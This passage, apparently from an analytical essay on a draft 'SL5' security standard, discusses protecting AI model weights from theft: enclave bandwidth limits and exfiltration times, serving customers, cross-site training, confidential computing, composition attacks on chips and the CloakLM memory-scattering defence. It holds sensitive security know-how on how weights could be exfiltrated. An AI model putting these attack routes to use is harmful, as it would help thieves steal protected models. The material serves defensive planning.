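| 1 Gbit/s | 67 minutes | 31 million |
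| 20 Gbit/s | 200 seconds | 625 million |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would crowd out normal traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who used only 1% of a 1 Mbit/s link to avoid notice would need almost 13 years. But an attacker who is prepared to spend years can wait the 46 days it takes using the whole link, so the limit mainly gives the company time to notice the theft.

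The company also has to count every route by which the weights could leave. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has a 1 Mbit/s link, an intruder in all ten could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in under five days. Compressing the weights to 2 bits each before sending them would halve that time but make the model somewhat worse.

Reinforcement learning with tools needs a faster link than answering employees' questions does. Beam's training run produced about 41 rollouts per second. If each contained 32,000 tokens and all of them left the enclave, the traffic would be about 42 Mbit/s, fast enough to steal 500 GB in 26 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its output crosses the boundary. If only a tenth of the tokens were commands for the sandbox, the link could be ten times slower, and stealing 500 GB would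 take 11 days.

A speed limit can't prevent a different kind of theft, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The draft therefore counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

### Customers outside the network

The draft does not provide for serving outside customers. It says the SL5 network contains "no publicly accessible system components" and prohibits all external connections. It describes only internal deployment, for example to a laboratory's own automated researchers.

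Thiergart and colleagues justify this by their main use case, a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a laboratory to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That may be true one day, but AI companies now rely on customers for revenue. OpenAI took the opposite view in 2024, writing that nearly all the benefit of weights to society comes from using them online. It called the term "airgap" underspecified and preferred flexible isolation, which would let the most sensitive work run offline but would not suit internet-facing tools.

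To sell access to a protected model, a company following the draft would have to move a copy to a less protected network. Each company decides which models need SL5 protection, so it could remove a model from the list at release. The strict network would then protect only unreleased models, and a thief could wait for the release and attack the less protected copy.

An enclave with a narrow gateway for customers would be a compromise, though it would break the draft's ban on outside connections. Suppose a service sends out 10 million tokens per second. At 4 bytes each, that is 320 Mbit/s, enough to transfer 500 GB in about three and a half hours. If the company divided the service evenly among 100 enclaves, each link would need only 3.2 Mbit/s, and a thief inside one enclave would need more than 14 days to send out the same amount. But a flaw in the inference engine they all run might let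 a thief break into all 100 and cut the time back to about three and a half hours.

### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave has to fit in one building, and no network can connect two enclaves directly. Within an enclave, a trainer can send new weights to the rollout engines as often as needed. If the trainer and the engines are in different buildings, the outgoing limit restricts these transfers.

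A link that delivers a 500 GB copy of the model every ten minutes has to carry about 6.7 Gbit/s, so a thief could also steal the model in ten minutes. Sending only the changed weights, as ROSE does, would reduce the bandwidth needed. A 60 GB update every ten minutes needs 0.8 Gbit/s, but a thief could still steal a full copy in 83 minutes at that rate, which is far too fast for an enclave.

The draft proposes carrying larger transfers on encrypted disks. Disks can move plenty of data, since a courier who delivers 2 TB in four hours averages 1.1 Gbit/s. But the wait between deliveries is too long for a conventional training run, which exchanges gradients at every step. At one delivery a day, a run of 100,000 steps would take 274 years.

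Thiergart and colleagues say training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They mention one speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients by disk once a day. Each site would have to work for a day without the others' latest updates, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would learn well this way. In Li, Zhou and Lan's small experiment, training on rollouts from out-of-date weights reduced accuracy considerably, even after correction.

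The draft lists the problem as an open question and includes a request for evidence on whether long-distance connections can be made secure enough against a state. Even perfect encryption would solve only part of the problem. It would stop an outsider from reading the traffic between two enclaves, but an intruder at either end could still use a fast line to move the weights. If the line led only to an equally strict enclave, the weights would remain protected, so a future version of the draft could reasonably allow faster links between enclaves than out of them.

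### Confidential computing and attestation

Limiting the network does little against someone who controls the building or the host, the ordinary computer that an AI chip is attached to. Confidential computing is meant to address this by protecting data while a chip is using it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), based on a study involving more than 20 experts, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security.

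In the version that the SL5 draft calls for, the process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where the host's software can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, and records a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware it loads.
3. The chip signs this record with its secret key and sends it to a server that controls access to the weights. This step is called attestation.
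4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If both are correct, it releases a key that lets this particular chip decrypt the weights.
5. The chip blocks the host from part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights and runs the model.
6. The chip encrypts the results before it lets the host read them.

An intruder who steals the files from storage gets only encrypted data, and an intruder who controls the host can't read the weights in the chip's memory. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that only authorised GPUs should be able to decrypt its weights, so a stolen file would be useless on a machine without one.

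Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An inference engine with an unprotected function for replacing weights would pass the check if its fingerprint were on the approved list. Attestation is also more work when code changes often. A serving team may run the same engine for weeks, while researchers may change their training code several times a day, and each version would need approval. Gekker and colleagues note that most current projects concentrate on inference, although training systems hold equally sensitive material.

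### What current chips lack

According to a whitepaper on confidential inference from Anthropic, this protection can extend to an AI chip in two ways. The chip can have its own protection, or a protected area in the host's main processor can extend its protection to the chip. With the second approach, the security of the weights depends on both devices.

Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the host's main processor for memory isolation and code verification, whereas SL5 would require the AI chip itself to control both. Commercial guarantees also exclude physical attacks. The weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing circuits and memory, such as a mechanism that erases the data if someone opens the chip.

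Current chips also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which individually approved operations leak the weights when combined. For example, one approved operation might copy numbers from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second might send the contents of the output area to the host. A compromised host could use the first to copy some weights into the output area and the second to retrieve them.

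One remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC demonstrates. The other is to merge many operations into one larger program and check that it can't leak anything. This needs no help from the chipmaker, but engineers have to redo the check whenever they change the program.

Large models are also harder to protect because they run on many chips. Jain and colleagues explain that Nvidia's protection covers the links within a group of chips but not the ordinary network between racks, and that a single unprotected machine in the group breaks the guarantee. They cite measurements showing that confidential computing adds a 10% to 20% delay, and say this is why most companies don't use it for inference.

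A more radical option is a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation itself. Gekker and colleagues outline a design with no operating system to attack, in which an operator can write the weights once and the module then accepts only inference requests. Such a device could not train the model it holds, so security planners could rely on serving hardware being different from training hardware. A complete module is probably several years away, and its developers would still have to stop attackers from reconstructing the model from its answers.

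### Hiding weights in memory during serving

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for companies that serve models on rented hardware. They argue that a model is more exposed during serving than during training. The company puts copies of the finished model on many kinds of machine in other companies' data centres, which it controls less than its training clusters. Those copies stay in memory unchanged for long periods, so a thief can capture pieces at different times and combine them.

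The point about the number of copies is convincing, but the point about changing weights is weaker. A thief who copies a whole checkpoint near the end of training gets almost the finished model. The ROSE experiments found that about 99% of the stored weights can stay the same from one step to the next during reinforcement learning, so pieces captured at different times would still mostly fit together. The training side may also hold the more valuable model, because the company has not released it yet.

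CloakLM protects against attackers who can read the raw contents of a GPU's memory, or the traffic between the GPU and its host, but have not broken into the serving software. Serving software normally puts each layer's weights in one continuous stretch of memory, in order, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. To make interpretation harder, CloakLM fills the idle capacity of the link between host and GPU with meaningless traffic, loads the layers in random order, and scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2 MB pages. It can also reshuffle the pages while the model is running.

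CloakLM cut the share of Llama 3.1 8B's memory in continuous stretches from 91% to about 2%. The researchers then could not reassemble even 64 MB of a model from a raw copy in about eight hours, because 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. Without CloakLM, they could reassemble up to 11 GB in the same time.

| | Measured cost or effect |
|---|---|
| Time to generate tokens | No measurable change |
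| Extra loading time from the added traffic | 9.1 seconds for 8 billion weights, 35.5 seconds for 30 billion |
| One reshuffle of the pages | About 1.5 to 3 seconds |
| Time for a thief to extract 48 GB over the host link | Over 8 minutes, up from about 45 seconds |

Performance stayed stable when the software reshuffled the pages once every 1,500 steps of inference, but fell when it reshuffled them more often. Jain and colleagues measured all this on Nvidia's L40S, a smaller GPU than frontier laboratories typically use, with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. At about 1.1 seconds per billion weights, a trillion-weight model would take an extra 18 minutes to load, unless its many GPUs could load their shares in parallel.

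The tested attacks were also fairly simple. In the memory test, the thief tried different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A more skilled thief might look for statistical patterns that show which pages belong together. The attack on the link between host and GPU used a simulated spying device and targeted a small image classifier, not a language model.

CloakLM offers no protection if an intruder controls the host, because whoever controls the host can find every page. Confidential computing is designed for that case, so a company could sensibly use both. Neither replaces the limit on outgoing data, which still works if the intruder gets past everything else.

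### One boundary or two zones

A laboratory could put all access to its weights inside one strict boundary, or run separate training and serving zones with different rules, accounts and keys.

Separate zones are cheaper, at least at first. A company can add access rules to the clusters it already has, while SL5 needs shielded buildings, specially vetted staff and chips with features that manufacturers take years to develop. The draft does not estimate the cost. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach this level. But if a cheap serving zone holds the same weights as an expensive training zone, the savings may not be worthwhile, because a thief needs only one copy.

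The strict boundary would also slow research, but each rule affects some kinds of work more than others. Requiring signed code is a small burden for a serving team that rarely changes its software, but a large one for interpretability researchers, who often write a short program, look at the result and change it. Banning outside connections is difficult for serving and easier for pre-training, which mostly needs stored data. Separate zones let a company give each team the rules it can best tolerate. Anthropic's isolated prototypes may eventually show how large the slowdown is.

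Separating training and serving into two zones limits the damage from a single breach, but it increases the risk of theft for any model held in both. Suppose an intruder has a 4% chance each year of breaking into any one zone, and the break-ins are independent. A model held in both zones then has about a 7.8% chance of being stolen each year. If one zone handled both training and serving, the chance would be 4%, but an intruder who got in could take everything, including unreleased models and the optimizer state.

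This favours dividing enclaves by model instead of by stage. The draft allows a company to have several enclaves, so the company could use a separate one, with its own keys and administrators, for an unreleased model's training, testing and internal inference. Attestation could ensure that each model's key goes only to chips in that model's enclave. A breach of an older model's enclave would then not expose the new model, provided the two enclaves don't share accounts or an unpatched flaw.

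Such a division reduces flexibility, because the company can't lend idle serving chips to a training run in another enclave, as ROSE would. It also leaves research ideas less well protected than weights. According to a later RAND report, the techniques behind a model are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief who reached only the outer network might still get much of what a rival would need to train a similar model, even without the weights.
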